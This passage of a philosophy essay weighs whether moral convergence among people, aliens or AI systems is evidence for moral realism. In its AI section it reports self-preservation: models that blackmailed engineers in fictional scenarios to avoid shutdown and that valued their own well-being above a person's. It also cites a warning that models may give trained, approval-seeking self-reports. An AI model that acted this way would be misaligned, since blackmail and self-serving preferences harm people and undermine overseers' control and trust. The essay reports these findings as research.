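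Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He conceded that realists would face a serious problem if this was false. If other people still disagreed with us deeply in those conditions, we could hardly suppose that we alone could recognise the truth. We would have to conclude that nobody could, and Parfit thought we could not then rationally believe there was any truth to recognise.

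The last step is weaker than the others, because a truth can exist even if nobody can find it. Learning that nobody could recognise moral truths would lower the probability of realism mainly for people who had thought we could probably detect such truths if they existed.

Suppose we start by giving realism a probability of 0.5, and that ideal reasoners would agree about most basic moral questions with probability 0.8 if realism is true and 0.5 if it is false. Learning that they would agree would raise the probability of realism to about 0.62, and learning that they would not would lower it to about 0.29.

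We can observe only ordinary people, not ideal reasoners, and most ordinary disagreements would be likely whether or not ideal reasoners would agree. Suppose a disagreement had a 0.9 chance of arising if ideal reasoners would agree, and was certain to arise if they would not. Observing it would lower the probability of realism only from 0.5 to 0.49. A disagreement that persisted among informed and impartial people would be stronger evidence against realism. If its chances were 0.3 and 0.9, observing it would lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.41. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why one careful study like Brandt's can provide more evidence than a long list of strange customs.

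Leiter thinks disagreement among philosophers is the best evidence against realism, because philosophers come closest to ideal conditions. They know one another's arguments and have had time to think. Parfit suggested in 1984 that it was too early to draw this conclusion, since people had pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time. That was a fair reason to expect slow progress, but it gets weaker if secular philosophers keep disagreeing about the same questions.

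The argument from disagreement among philosophers can also prove too much. Philosophers disagree just as persistently about whether moral realism is true, and few conclude that there is no fact about whether it is. In *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, Enoch argues that disagreement does not undermine robust realism, and is surprised that so many people think it does.

Sarah McGrath argues, more modestly, that a believer does not know a moral claim if another person denies it and there is no more reason to think that person is mistaken than to think the believer is. If so, many people who are confident about capital punishment or eating meat may well lack the knowledge they think they have. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument does not extend easily to claims that almost every ethicist accepts, such as that parents have a responsibility to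 look after their children. It also leaves open whether there are moral truths that people could come to know.

As with the ideal observer, even perfect agreement among ideal reasoners would not settle whether realism or constructivism is true. Smith's theory is close to constructivism. He held that there are moral truths only if fully rational creatures would converge in what they desire. If moral truths consist in facts about those desires, then moral truths are not stance-independent.

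### Agreement for bad reasons

Smith's argument also depends on why people agree. Hassan points out that a speaker can win an argument by being eloquent or attractive, and that people may go along with the majority because they are afraid to stand out. In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light that appeared to move. At first they reported very different movements, but when they had to describe what they saw to a group, their reports converged, even though none of the movements was real.

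People can also agree because agreement is useful. A football team needs shirts of the same colour, but it doesn't much matter which colour. Powerful groups can reward people who adopt their values and penalise those who don't, and later generations may hold those values sincerely. Hassan concludes that anyone who treats moral convergence as evidence for realism must first show that good arguments produced the convergence.

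Huemer replies to this sort of argument that if anti-realists would count disagreement as evidence against realism, they must count agreement as evidence for it. Hassan denies this, but Bayes' rule supports Huemer as long as "agreement" and "disagreement" refer to the only two possible results of the same test. Even then, agreement may raise the probability of realism very little if conformity or pressure would probably have produced it even if realism were false.

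Researchers could reduce this problem by assembling groups that start with opposite majority views and giving them the same facts and arguments. If people were only conforming, each group would tend to settle on its initial majority view. If both groups settled on the same view, conformity would explain the result poorly, although shared human emotions might still explain it well.

Realists should apply the same standard to agreement that they apply to disagreement. If the Chinese and American students' disagreement is weak evidence against realism because they had not reflected enough, then the agreement that Curry and colleagues found is weak evidence for it, since most people in those 60 societies presumably learned their values with as little reflection.

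## Does the historical spread of liberal values count for realism?

If people can detect moral truths, their moral views should improve over the centuries, as their views about disease and the stars have. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that they have improved, and that realists can explain this better than anti-realists. His evidence is the spread of what he calls liberalism, an outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, promotes respect for individual dignity, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this broad sense, but Huemer thinks most people in history were not.

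| Issue | Earlier | By the time Huemer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Murder in Europe | About 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 | About 3 |
| Execution | Medieval capital crimes included gossip and stealing cabbages | Reserved for far fewer crimes |
| Slavery | Widely accepted, including by Aristotle | Illegal in every country |
| Votes for women | Denied even in democracies | Common, after spreading from about 1920 |
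| Democracy | No genuine democracies in 1800 | About half of all countries |

Huemer thinks people's values changed along with their practices. In 1804 the American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed a former treasury secretary, Alexander Hamilton, in a duel over some disparaging remarks. Respected politicians would not consider doing this now. Huemer also argues that Britain gave up its empire partly because the British had a conscience. If Gandhi had led protests against Genghis Khan, Khan would probably have had him killed.

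Huemer is most impressed that views on so many issues moved in the same direction, for centuries, in almost every part of the world. He thinks this happened because liberalism is correct and people have slowly been discovering that it is.

### How solid is the trend?

The oldest data are the most disputed. Huemer cites estimates that killings account for 10% to 30% of deaths in small-scale societies. For prehistory, he relies on skeletons from sixteen archaeological sites. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson has objected that such lists over-represent unusually violent sites, so ordinary prehistoric life may have been much safer.

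Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, disputes the claim that the past was mostly illiberal, though he accepts that foragers often fought their neighbours. According to the anthropologists he cites, no known group of nomadic foragers lets one man give orders to another, and all of them share the meat of large animals. If our ancestors lived like this until farming began about 10,000 years ago, the recent spread of liberal values is partly a return to older ones. That is hard to reconcile with the slow, cumulative discovery of moral truths. But forager women usually had less political influence than men, and outsiders had almost no protection.

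Murder rates are also a poor measure of values. The American rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and Cofnas points out that nobody thinks Americans disapproved of murder less in 1990. He attributes most of the decline to better policing.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, suspects that the trend looks smoother than it was because people pick examples that fit it and look at history from a Western perspective. Also, even if a society's values had drifted at random, its members would probably find their ancestors' values more shocking the further back they looked, because they would judge them by their own. Huemer can answer that random drift would not lead so many societies to the same values. Hopster agrees that there has been a real shift, especially in the last two centuries, and that it needs explaining.

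### Three challenges to anti-realists

Huemer's first challenge, which Hopster calls the scope challenge, is that natural selection is too slow to explain recent moral change. The laws that segregated black Americans ended in the 1960s, but not because a gene for racism died out. There is also no sign that supporters of democracy have had more children than supporters of dictatorship. Evolution may well explain why people favoured their own group and admired conquerors, but Huemer welcomes that explanation because it suggests that liberals have been overcoming a bias.

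The second is the coincidence challenge. Someone who gives each reform its own separate cause has to treat it as luck that they all fit one coherent outlook. For example, slavery may have become less profitable as countries industrialised, but that would not by itself explain why torture also came to seem repugnant, war less glorious and votes for women more reasonable.

Hopster's third label, the inference challenge, concerns moral reasoning. People who reason from respecting their own tribe's interests to respecting those of outsiders need the premise that there is no morally relevant difference between the two groups. That premise is not a truth of logic, and Huemer thinks people see its truth by intuition.

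Huemer's account of progress requires only that some people be a little less biased than others and notice some of their society's mistakes. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions, but he thought atheists could not be trusted to keep their promises and should not be tolerated. Once people had accepted Locke's view, it was easier for later reformers to go further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they argue better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or politicians.

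He then explains how the injustice of slavery could help explain its abolition without causing anything:

1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

This is a good reply to the complaint that injustice cannot cause anything. But an error theorist can make the same prediction by replacing the first two premises with the claims that moral beliefs tend to become more liberal and that slavery is illiberal. The argument supports realism only if realism makes the trend toward liberal beliefs more likely.

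Realism does not by itself predict the spread of liberal values, even with the assumption that people can detect moral facts. If the world had converged on honour and obedience, a realist could have said that people were discovering the importance of those values. Huemer answers that liberalism was already a plausible candidate for the moral truth because its three parts fit together well. This helps a little, but the people who find liberalism plausible mostly grew up after the trend had shaped their societies.

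### Were the reforms really separate?

Anti-realists can answer the scope challenge easily. Street, for example, already gives culture and reflection a large role.

Hopster answers the coincidence challenge by arguing that the reforms influenced one another. Movements for racial and sexual equality in the United States both appealed to rights, even when they did not support each other. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. The governments that endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 had negotiated it at the United Nations after living through the same war, so they did not reach their decisions independently.

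The reforms also shared causes. Many countries grew richer, healthier and better educated around the same time, and trade brought people of different ethnicities into regular contact. Hopster thinks moral norms help people cooperate, so societies with similar problems will often adopt similar norms.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that, if realism is false, each of five reforms had a 50% chance of going in the liberal direction. The chance that all five would do so was about 3% if the reforms were independent, but 50% if a single cause drove them all. Suppose also that the chance of all five going in that direction was 80% if realism is true and people can detect moral facts. The likelihood ratio in favour of this combined view is then about 26 if the reforms were independent, but only 1.6 if they had a single cause. Because of the links Hopster describes,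 the real figure is much closer to 1.6. It is lower still for realism alone, because a realist who doubts that people can detect moral facts has no special reason to expect the trend.

Hopster answers the inference challenge by appealing to consistency. Suppose a dog owner condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat, and a friend asks what the difference is. She will feel pressure either to find one or to change her mind, and she need not perceive a stance-independent truth to feel it. But as Hopster admits, she could also become consistent by ceasing to condemn dog fighting. Consistency explains why people revise their views, but not why they so often revise them by caring about more individuals.

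To explain why values moved in a liberal direction, Hopster relies partly on lessons from history. Europeans who had lived under Nazi rule had seen what a violent, racist government does to people. That knowledge and their hatred of the results would have been enough to change their politics, even without the moral truth that a realist will say they learned.

The timing of abolition also favours Hopster. People had argued against slavery long before the abolitionists succeeded, and the philosopher Nigel Pleasants thinks they succeeded when they did because wage labour had become a workable alternative. Huemer can reply that people resist moral truths that are expensive to accept. That is plausible, but economic change would still explain why people accepted this one in the nineteenth century and not earlier.

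Hopster claims that anti-realists have another advantage in that they can explain moral reversals as easily as moral progress. I doubt this is much of an advantage, because if a view makes progress and reversal equally likely, neither is evidence for it.

### Self-interest, empathy and Arvan's reply

On Hopster's account, it is partly an accident that the world's shared values turned out to be liberal. Cofnas thinks it was no accident, because most people in any hierarchy are near the bottom and do not like being abused. Foragers could gang up on a bully, but peasants had a much harder time resisting an army, so progress was slow. When majorities gained power, they usually demanded better treatment for themselves.

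Their demands led other people to claim the same rights. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges answered the revolutionaries' declaration of the rights of man with a declaration of the rights of woman. Cofnas asks why, if the revolutionaries had discovered a truth about equality, they had not applied it to everyone from the start.

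Empathy also helped spread liberal values. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to arouse sympathy for slaves, and it became one of the best-selling books of its century. Cofnas adds that as states became better at keeping the peace, people saw less violence and so became more sensitive to it. He thinks evolution explains empathy without assuming any moral truths. A realist could say that empathy is how people perceive that suffering matters, but would then have to answer the evolutionary argument again.

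Cofnas concludes that the spread of liberal values supports neither realism nor anti-realism, since both realists and anti-realists should expect it. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts this for robust realism but defends a different view, that moral truths are truths about what it is rational for people to do given their own ends. If oppression leads to revolt, even oppressors may have long-term reasons to treat people fairly. On this view, societies that became more liberal out of self-interest were moving towards the moral truth.

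Arvan points out that philosophers in this tradition disagree about the details, which makes their theories testable. David Gauthier thinks rational people accept fair rules because markets left alone cause harms, such as pollution, that everyone has reason to prevent. Arvan's own theory is that people cannot predict their future interests, so it is prudent to avoid the risks of breaking moral norms. Historians could look for signs of either process. If reforms tended to follow market failures, for instance, that would support Gauthier's theory.

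Such findings could explain why people adopted liberal values, but Arvan needs separate philosophical arguments to show that prudence and morality are the same thing. He concedes that some kings and slaveholders may have benefited from oppression all their lives, which raises the question of whether they had any moral reason to stop. He also describes these moral truths as stance-dependent, so his theory is not realism in the sense used here. A naturalist realist who identifies rightness with what impartially promotes well-being could make a similar argument and keep stance-independence, but an error theorist could accept all the same history.

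### Should a learner's views drift?

The economist Robin Hanson objects more generally that a rational person should not be able to predict which way new evidence will change her mind. If she expects to become more confident in a view, she should raise her confidence in it now.

In the example of the neighbour's lamp, an observer starts 50% confident that she is at home. There is a 60% chance that the lamp is lit, which would raise his confidence to 2/3, and a 40% chance that it is dark, which would lower it to 1/4. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by their chances, is 50%.

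In *Info Has No Trend*, Hanson compares moral opinions to share prices. If investors knew that next month's news would raise a price, they would buy now, and the price would rise at once. He concludes that new information cannot be the main cause of long, well-known moral trends.

This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know where morality is going, but a smaller one for a historian looking back. Someone who knows the neighbour is at home expects the observer's confidence to rise on average, from 50% to about 58%, because the lamp is lit on 80% of evenings when the neighbour is home. Similarly, if liberalism is true, rational people would tend to become more confident of it, and a historian could see the trend even though none of those people could have predicted it.

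Huemer also never says that societies learn rationally. On his account, bias and custom hold people back, so each generation moves only a short way, which could produce a predictable trend. But anyone who accepts this explanation of a trend that is still going on should adopt now the views they expect their descendants to hold. Hanson suggests asking, for each direction morality might take, whether one would defer to the future. He quotes the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who predicted growing concern for animals and growing acceptance of forced labour. Somin was least sure of his own views about animals, but he said that wider acceptance of forced labour would be little evidence of whether it was right. Most people would probably react as he did, which suggests that they do not really treat moral trends as evidence of moral truth.

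Hanson attributes the trend to wealth. In *Testing Moral Progress*, he reports that one of the two main ways in which national values differ is strongly correlated with national income, and that when a country suddenly gets richer, its values shift in the same direction. Moral learning should spread around the world as people hear one another's views, so it cannot easily explain why countries differ so much at any one time. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue that takes Hanson's side, compares the trend to a change in clothing. Rich people once wore ornate clothes to show that they could afford them, and they stopped because industry made such clothes cheap, not because plain clothes are objectively correct.

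Huemer objected that aristocrats were rich and secure but hardly liberal. Hanson replies that what is true of countries need not be true of the people in them. For example, rich countries have much lower birth rates than poor ones, even where their rich and poor citizens have about the same number of children. This is a good reply, but the correlation between wealth and liberal values doesn't show how wealth changes values. If it changes them by giving people education and time to think, Huemer can say that wealth helps people discover moral truths.

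Hanson returns to the subject in *Choose*, where he argues that rational people should reach the same conclusion whatever order they get the evidence in. But people who learn their own culture's morality first and hear about others later usually keep their own. He thinks they must limit their moral claims to their own culture, admit that they did not form their moral views rationally, become much less certain of them, or explain why their culture is an exception.

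Huemer chooses the last option. He believes that the earth is about 4.5 billion years old because that is the accepted view in his culture. In most cultures, trusting the accepted experts would have misled him about this, but his own culture has science. He thinks his culture also has a reliable process for improving moral views. But we can test scientific methods by their predictions, whereas the main sign that the moral process is reliable is that it produced views we now share.

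### Rich autocracies and declining democracies

The four explanations suggest different things about countries that become rich without becoming free, and about what happens when freedom declines.

| Explanation of the trend | In rich countries without free debate | When democracy declines |
|---|---|---|
| Moral learning (Huemer) | Values are less liberal than in equally rich countries with free debate | Informed people keep their liberal views, and the decline is eventually reversed |
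| Wealth (Hanson) | Values become more liberal anyway | The decline follows a loss of wealth |
| Self-interest and empathy (Cofnas) | Groups with bargaining power get better treatment | People have become more fearful, or rulers have become harder to resist |
| Linked causes (Hopster) | Values depend on contact with liberal countries | The decline spreads from country to country, as reforms once did |

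Huemer wrote when democracy seemed likely to keep spreading. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The share of people living in autocracies had risen from 50% in 2005 to 74%. Over the same period, the number of countries becoming more autocratic rose from 12 to 44, while the number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18. Torture, one of Huemer's examples of a declining practice, had become substantially worse in 33 countries over ten years.

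The size of the decline depends on the measure. Democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level for the average person, but only to its 1995 level for the average country. Fifty years ago there were just 36 democracies. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that only 21% of people live in countries rated Free, down from 46% two decades earlier, but that 76 of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005 have kept that rating throughout.

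These figures describe institutions, and a military coup does not show that anyone has changed their mind about democracy. But Huemer counted the spread of democracy as evidence for his view, so he should count its retreat as some evidence against it. Two decades of decline do not outweigh two centuries of change, and his account allows for setbacks. Still, the decline makes it less plausible that liberal progress is steady, like the growth of scientific knowledge.

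They are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Hanson's view, because the world has become much richer since 2005. The Gulf monarchies are a persistent problem for it too, since several are very rich and, as Nord and colleagues note, they are among the most autocratic countries in the world. Hanson can say that his claim was about values, which may change long before governments do. Cofnas can explain why rulers with modern police forces are hard to remove, but he has more trouble explaining elected leaders who attack democratic institutions, whom Freedom House lists among the main causes of the decline. These leaders' supporters may feel threatened, or may care only about their own treatment.

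Surveys that tracked moral opinions in equally rich countries, some with free debate and some without, would help decide between Huemer's explanation and Hanson's. If free debate made no difference, it would be hard to believe that reformers had been winning by argument. If it made a large difference, that would be some evidence that argument improves moral views, though constructivists would expect the same result.

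How people treat those who cannot bargain or protest would be a more useful test between Huemer's explanation and Cofnas's. Concern for animals has grown in many countries, and empathy can explain this but self-interest cannot. Distant foreigners are a harder test, since the moral equality of persons applies to them as much as to anyone. Cofnas notes that the United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and that in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought this was too much while only 6% thought it was too little. If people had become willing to give up more and more over a long period for strangers they would never meet and who could do nothing for them in return, that would be better evidence for Huemer than anything in his own list.

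## Would agreement among aliens or AI systems be evidence?

The societies that adopted liberal values had traded, fought and read one another's books for centuries, and their members all had similar brains. This shared history and biology could explain much of their agreement even if there were no moral truth. Minds with a separate history would have fewer such reasons to agree with us, so their agreement would be better evidence for moral truth.

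The novelist Liu Cixin, whose trilogy describes an alien invasion of Earth, warned people not to expect aliens to share human morality. *Moral realism and alien invasions* (2019), a blog post, interprets this as assuming that moral realism is false. Any sufficiently intelligent species would probably discover that nothing can travel faster than light. If it is equally objective that enslaving intelligent creatures is wrong, aliens might discover that too, whereas nobody expects them to share our sense of humour.

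The post accepts that evolution might have given aliens the same moral beliefs as us even if moral realism is false, but argues that agreement is still more likely if realism is true. This argument is right if intelligent minds can detect moral facts. How much more likely realism makes agreement depends on how strongly evolution pushes social species towards the same moral beliefs.

The most informative aliens would resemble Street's imagined lion-like philosophers. If males of some species had always killed their stepchildren, but the species concluded after long reflection that this was wrong, its evolutionary history would not explain the conclusion.

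### Counting independent agreements

Suppose an astronomer gives odds of 1:4 to the view that there are stance-independent moral truths and that intelligent minds can usually find them. She learns that an alien species has independently reached one of our moral conclusions, which she thinks is twice as likely if this view is true as if it is false. Her odds rise to 1:2. If nine more species have reached it independently, each doubles her odds again. Ten doublings multiply her original odds by 1,024, to 256:1, which raises her probability from 20% to 99.6%.

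If the other nine species copied their ethics from a book by the first, she has only one independent agreement, so her odds are only 1:2, a probability of 33%.

Even a small chance of copying can greatly weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose all ten species were certain to agree if the combined view is true, and each had a 50% chance of agreeing if it is false, but there was also a 10% chance that a hidden common cause would have made them all agree anyway. The probability of unanimous agreement if the view is false is then slightly over 10%, so the likelihood ratio is just under 10, and her odds rise only to about 2.5:1. Finding a thousand more species that agreed would hardly help, because the ratio cannot exceed 10 unless she reduces that 10% chance. If she could reduce it to 1%, the original ten species would raise her odds to about 23:1.

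### Other reasons to agree

Aliens and AI systems might agree with us because cooperation is useful to almost any agent. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) compares this with convergent evolution, which gave sharks and dolphins similar streamlined bodies. Any surviving social species will probably have a rule against freely killing its own members, so agreement on such rules is weak evidence for realism, as it is among human societies. It would be more surprising if aliens also thought it wrong to torment animals that could neither help nor harm them.

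AI systems may also agree because they learn from much of the same human writing and because their designers want similar things from them. A designer may be able to build in almost any ethics. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on documents discussing how a model should behave, before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Two models later trained on the same examples could still end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. So if ten AI systems value kindness and honesty because their companies wanted them to, their agreement does not provide ten independent pieces of evidence about moral truth.

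### Artificial philosophers and enlarged animal minds

We can't ask aliens, but people might be able to build minds that differ from ours and from one another. One proposal is to create AI philosophers by several methods. Developers might make one system much larger, have people and other AI systems grade a second system's arguments, and give others different theories of how to weigh evidence. If they all concluded that eating animals is wrong, this would be some evidence for that conclusion and for moral realism.

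The systems might agree only on a negative claim, such as that utilitarianism is false. Error theorists also believe this, because they think every moral theory is false. The agreement would support realism only if the systems rejected utilitarianism because they thought it gave the wrong answers, rather than because they thought there were no right answers.

Another proposal is to simulate a fly and an octopus, whose nervous system is much less centralised than ours, and then enlarge both minds until they can think about ethics. It would be striking if both had similar moral intuitions. Scientists have mapped all 139,255 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain, but nobody can yet simulate it realistically.

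However, a fly presumably has no moral opinions for the extra neurons to build on. Someone would have to decide what to add, and that decision might determine what the enlarged fly believed. Researchers could instead let the simulated animals evolve for millions of generations, but then natural selection might explain any agreement.

A more basic objection is that the arguments such minds gave would matter more than their agreement. Once computer checks had confirmed the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody needed to count how many AI systems believed it. One can reply that people reasonably trust scientists about vaccines without reading the trials. But scientists have earned this trust through results that others could test, and an artificial philosopher would have no such record in ethics.

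Every moral argument needs premises, and people accept those premises partly because of how they evolved and were brought up. If a mind with a very different origin found the same premises obvious, its agreement would support them in a way that no argument from those premises could.

### An experiment

Researchers could test the rival explanations by removing one possible cause of agreement at a time. They could train some AI systems on text without moral language, have designers with opposite values train others, and train a third group in simulated worlds where cooperation is never advantageous. They would teach every system the same non-moral facts. Then they would ask the systems about cases where cooperation gives no guidance, such as whether to spare a creature that can never return the favour.

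| Main cause of agreement | Training without moral text | Designers with opposite values | Worlds where cooperation never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text | Agreement disappears | Agreement survives | Agreement survives |
| Shared designers' aims | Agreement survives | Systems split by designer | Agreement survives |
| Benefits of cooperation | Agreement survives | Agreement survives | Agreement disappears |
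| Detection of moral truths | Agreement survives | Agreement survives | Agreement survives |

If several causes were at work, removing one might make little difference, so the researchers would also need a group with all three removed.

A system that had never been exposed to moral language would have no word for "wrong", so researchers would have to decide which of its concepts came closest. If they chose the one it applied to cruelty and theft, they would guarantee the agreement they were testing for. They could instead look for a concept that the system used to criticise actions even when they served its own goals. If it had no such concept, that would be some evidence against the view that any intelligent mind can detect moral truths.

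Agreement that survived every version of the experiment would count heavily against relativism. It would also count against Street's kind of constructivism, on which creatures with different starting values can end up with different moral truths. Error theorists would struggle to explain why unrelated minds had all made the same mistake. But Kantian constructivists think moral requirements come from the nature of rational agency, so they would expect any reasoner to recognise them. The experiment would not help us choose between their view and realism.

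### What present AI systems show

Nobody has run an experiment like this, but researchers have compared the values of existing language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Models that did better on a broad test of knowledge had more similar preferences, even when they belonged to different model families.

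Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. Some of the preferences they found do not look much like moral insight. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o's preferences between nations become much weaker, however, if the question makes clear what each choice gives up. A model can also prefer an outcome without judging it morally better.

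The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, a 2026 follow-up, applies a similar method to newer models from American and Chinese companies. Some of its questions are closer to ethics, such as which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing. Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that the models' rankings on the dashboard were nearly identical.

Parikh's own study shows that such agreement may mean little. He asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, and also to pick any word. When naming a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time, and when picking any word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. No tree is the correct answer, so models can agree without having discovered a truth. The most common virtue was "honesty", with only 23% of the answers, one of the lowest shares for any category's most common answer.

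Shared text alone does not easily explain these results. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to how common each word is in written language, their favourite answers would have had an average share of 12%, but the actual share was 63%. In the models whose training Parikh could follow stage by stage, the biggest shift towards the common answers came when developers trained them on examples of good responses. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found that models' answers had already become alike by this stage. Developers' methods therefore seem to matter as well as the text.

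*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences of language models and people about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Making a model ten times larger reduced the distance between its preferences and people's by about 21%. We would expect this if larger models are better at learning human opinions from text, whether or not those opinions are true.

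Models can also reach the same moral verdicts as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that most models' verdicts closely matched the human majority's, but that the models relied on different moral grounds than the human judges did. If the models had detected the same moral facts as people, we would expect their reasons to match too.

Some evidence suggests that models are not converging. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used a questionnaire based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements rest on several distinct foundations. The models differed from one another and from the American public in the foundations they relied on, and the differences increased with capability. *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in about 100 countries. *Godless hippies*,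 an investor's blog post about the results, reports that the models were surprisingly far apart, although most leaned towards individualism and self-expression.

Training also changes how models act. Models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reduced such behaviour in Anthropic's models by training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wanted its models to have, and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, also cut misconduct by more than a factor of three, although these texts were unrelated to the test scenarios.

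Li and colleagues' results suggest that different documents would have produced different values in these models. This counts against a realist who says that the models had learned to reason about ethics and were therefore getting closer to the truth. Asking the models whether realism is true doesn't help either. Lu (2026) says in *Meta-ethics and AI* that most describe themselves as pluralists, who believe in several universal moral principles that can conflict, and attributes this answer to their training.

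Current models are therefore much more like the nine species that copied a book than like ten independent species. Neither their agreement nor their disagreements are much evidence for or against realism, since developers' choices could easily have produced both.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A mind could know the moral truth and ignore it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a superintelligent system that cares only about winning at the board game Go. The system might work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and do it anyway.

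According to Häggström, we could rely on moral truth to change the system's goal only if three claims were all true:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Suppose the first claim, realism, has a probability of 0.5, the second has a probability of 0.6 if the first is true, and the third has a probability of 0.3 if the first two are. The probability of all three is 0.09. If a superintelligence knowingly did something terrible, at least one of the claims would be false. But if such behaviour were certain whenever any of the claims was false, observing it would lower the probability of realism only from 0.5 to about 0.45.

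AI systems could also come to share a goal without learning anything about ethics. In another of Häggström's examples, a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. A more powerful machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, threatens to destroy the first machine and every paperclip it can find unless the first machine adopts the same goal. If it does, the second machine will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips. The first machine agrees because this will lead to more paperclips. Both machines then have the goal of preserving ecosystems, but neither has discovered that ecosystems are valuable.

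AI systems' beliefs are therefore better evidence about realism than their goals, but those beliefs may be hard to find out. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, which collected self-reports from 22 models, warns that a model may say it opposes becoming deceptive only because developers trained it to give answers people approve of.

### Would reflection bring people together?

Powerful AI might also give people much more time and help to think about ethics. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) say they think it is unlikely that most people would then work out what is good and try to promote it because it is good. They reject the arguments that this will happen because people already agree about so much or because there has been so much moral progress.

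Their reasons depend partly on metaethics. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, says that if anti-realism is true, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to reach the same conclusions. Even people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to decide exactly which kinds of experience were best. If this is right, detailed agreement after free reflection would be strong evidence against most forms of anti-realism, because such agreement would be very unlikely if they were true.

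Failure to agree would be weaker evidence against stance-independent moral truth than agreement would be for it. The same summary describes several things that could prevent agreement even if there were moral truths. For example, false ideas might spread because they are catchy, or early decisions might limit what later generations could choose.

Suppose people would agree with probability 0.5 if the astronomer's combined view is true, and with probability 0.05 if it is false. Agreement would multiply her odds by 10, raising them from 1:4 to 2.5:1. Disagreement would multiply them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, lowering them only to about 1:7.6.

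*Science-informed normativity* (2022) suggests asking how far people's views about what they ought to do converge as they understand the world better, instead of asking whether realism is true. Researchers could make progress on that question, but the answer would not settle whether there are stance-independent truths, just as agreement among ideal reasoners would not.

Suppose instead that many AI systems with independent origins agreed with one another but not with us. Lu points out that if objective moral facts exist, a superintelligence would be much more likely to discover them than we are. The systems' agreement could therefore raise the probability of realism while lowering our confidence in our moral views. But if they all concluded that torturing criminals was good, many people would probably decide that something had gone wrong with the systems. A realist could reasonably give great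 weight to her conviction that torture is wrong. If she would dismiss every conclusion she disliked, however, she could not treat the systems' agreement with her as strong evidence.

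## Is moral realism as testable as belief in God?

A moral realist who dismisses every unwelcome result resembles a religious believer who does the same, and philosophers have often criticised the two together. McPherson (1961) observes in *Ayer on Religion* that A. J. Ayer set out a theory of ethics and rejected theology in a single chapter.

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer held that a statement is either true by definition or an empirical hypothesis, and that anything else is neither true nor false. He applied this test to people who claim to know moral truths by intuition. What seems certain to one of them may seem doubtful or false to another, and each can insist that he knows. An observation could settle a disagreement about an ordinary fact, but Ayer thought none could settle this one. He thought no observation could settle whether God exists either, so he considered "God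 exists" meaningless. He also rejected atheism, because the denial of a meaningless statement is also meaningless.

Ayer's criterion failed for a technical reason. No number of observations can prove a law of nature, so he asked for something weaker than proof. A statement passed if, together with other premises, it implied an observation that those premises did not imply by themselves. But "stealing is wrong" passes if we add the premise "if stealing is wrong, this cat is white", because the two together imply that the cat is white and the added premise alone does not. Any nonsense would pass the same way. Ayer admitted the problem in 1946 and proposed a stricter version. In 1949, the logician Alonzo Church showed that, for almost any statement, either it or its denial still passed.

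The premise about the cat is an auxiliary assumption that nobody has any reason to believe. A claim is testable to the extent that we can connect it to observations using assumptions we have independent reason to accept. Belief in God and moral realism both need such assumptions.

### The invisible gardener

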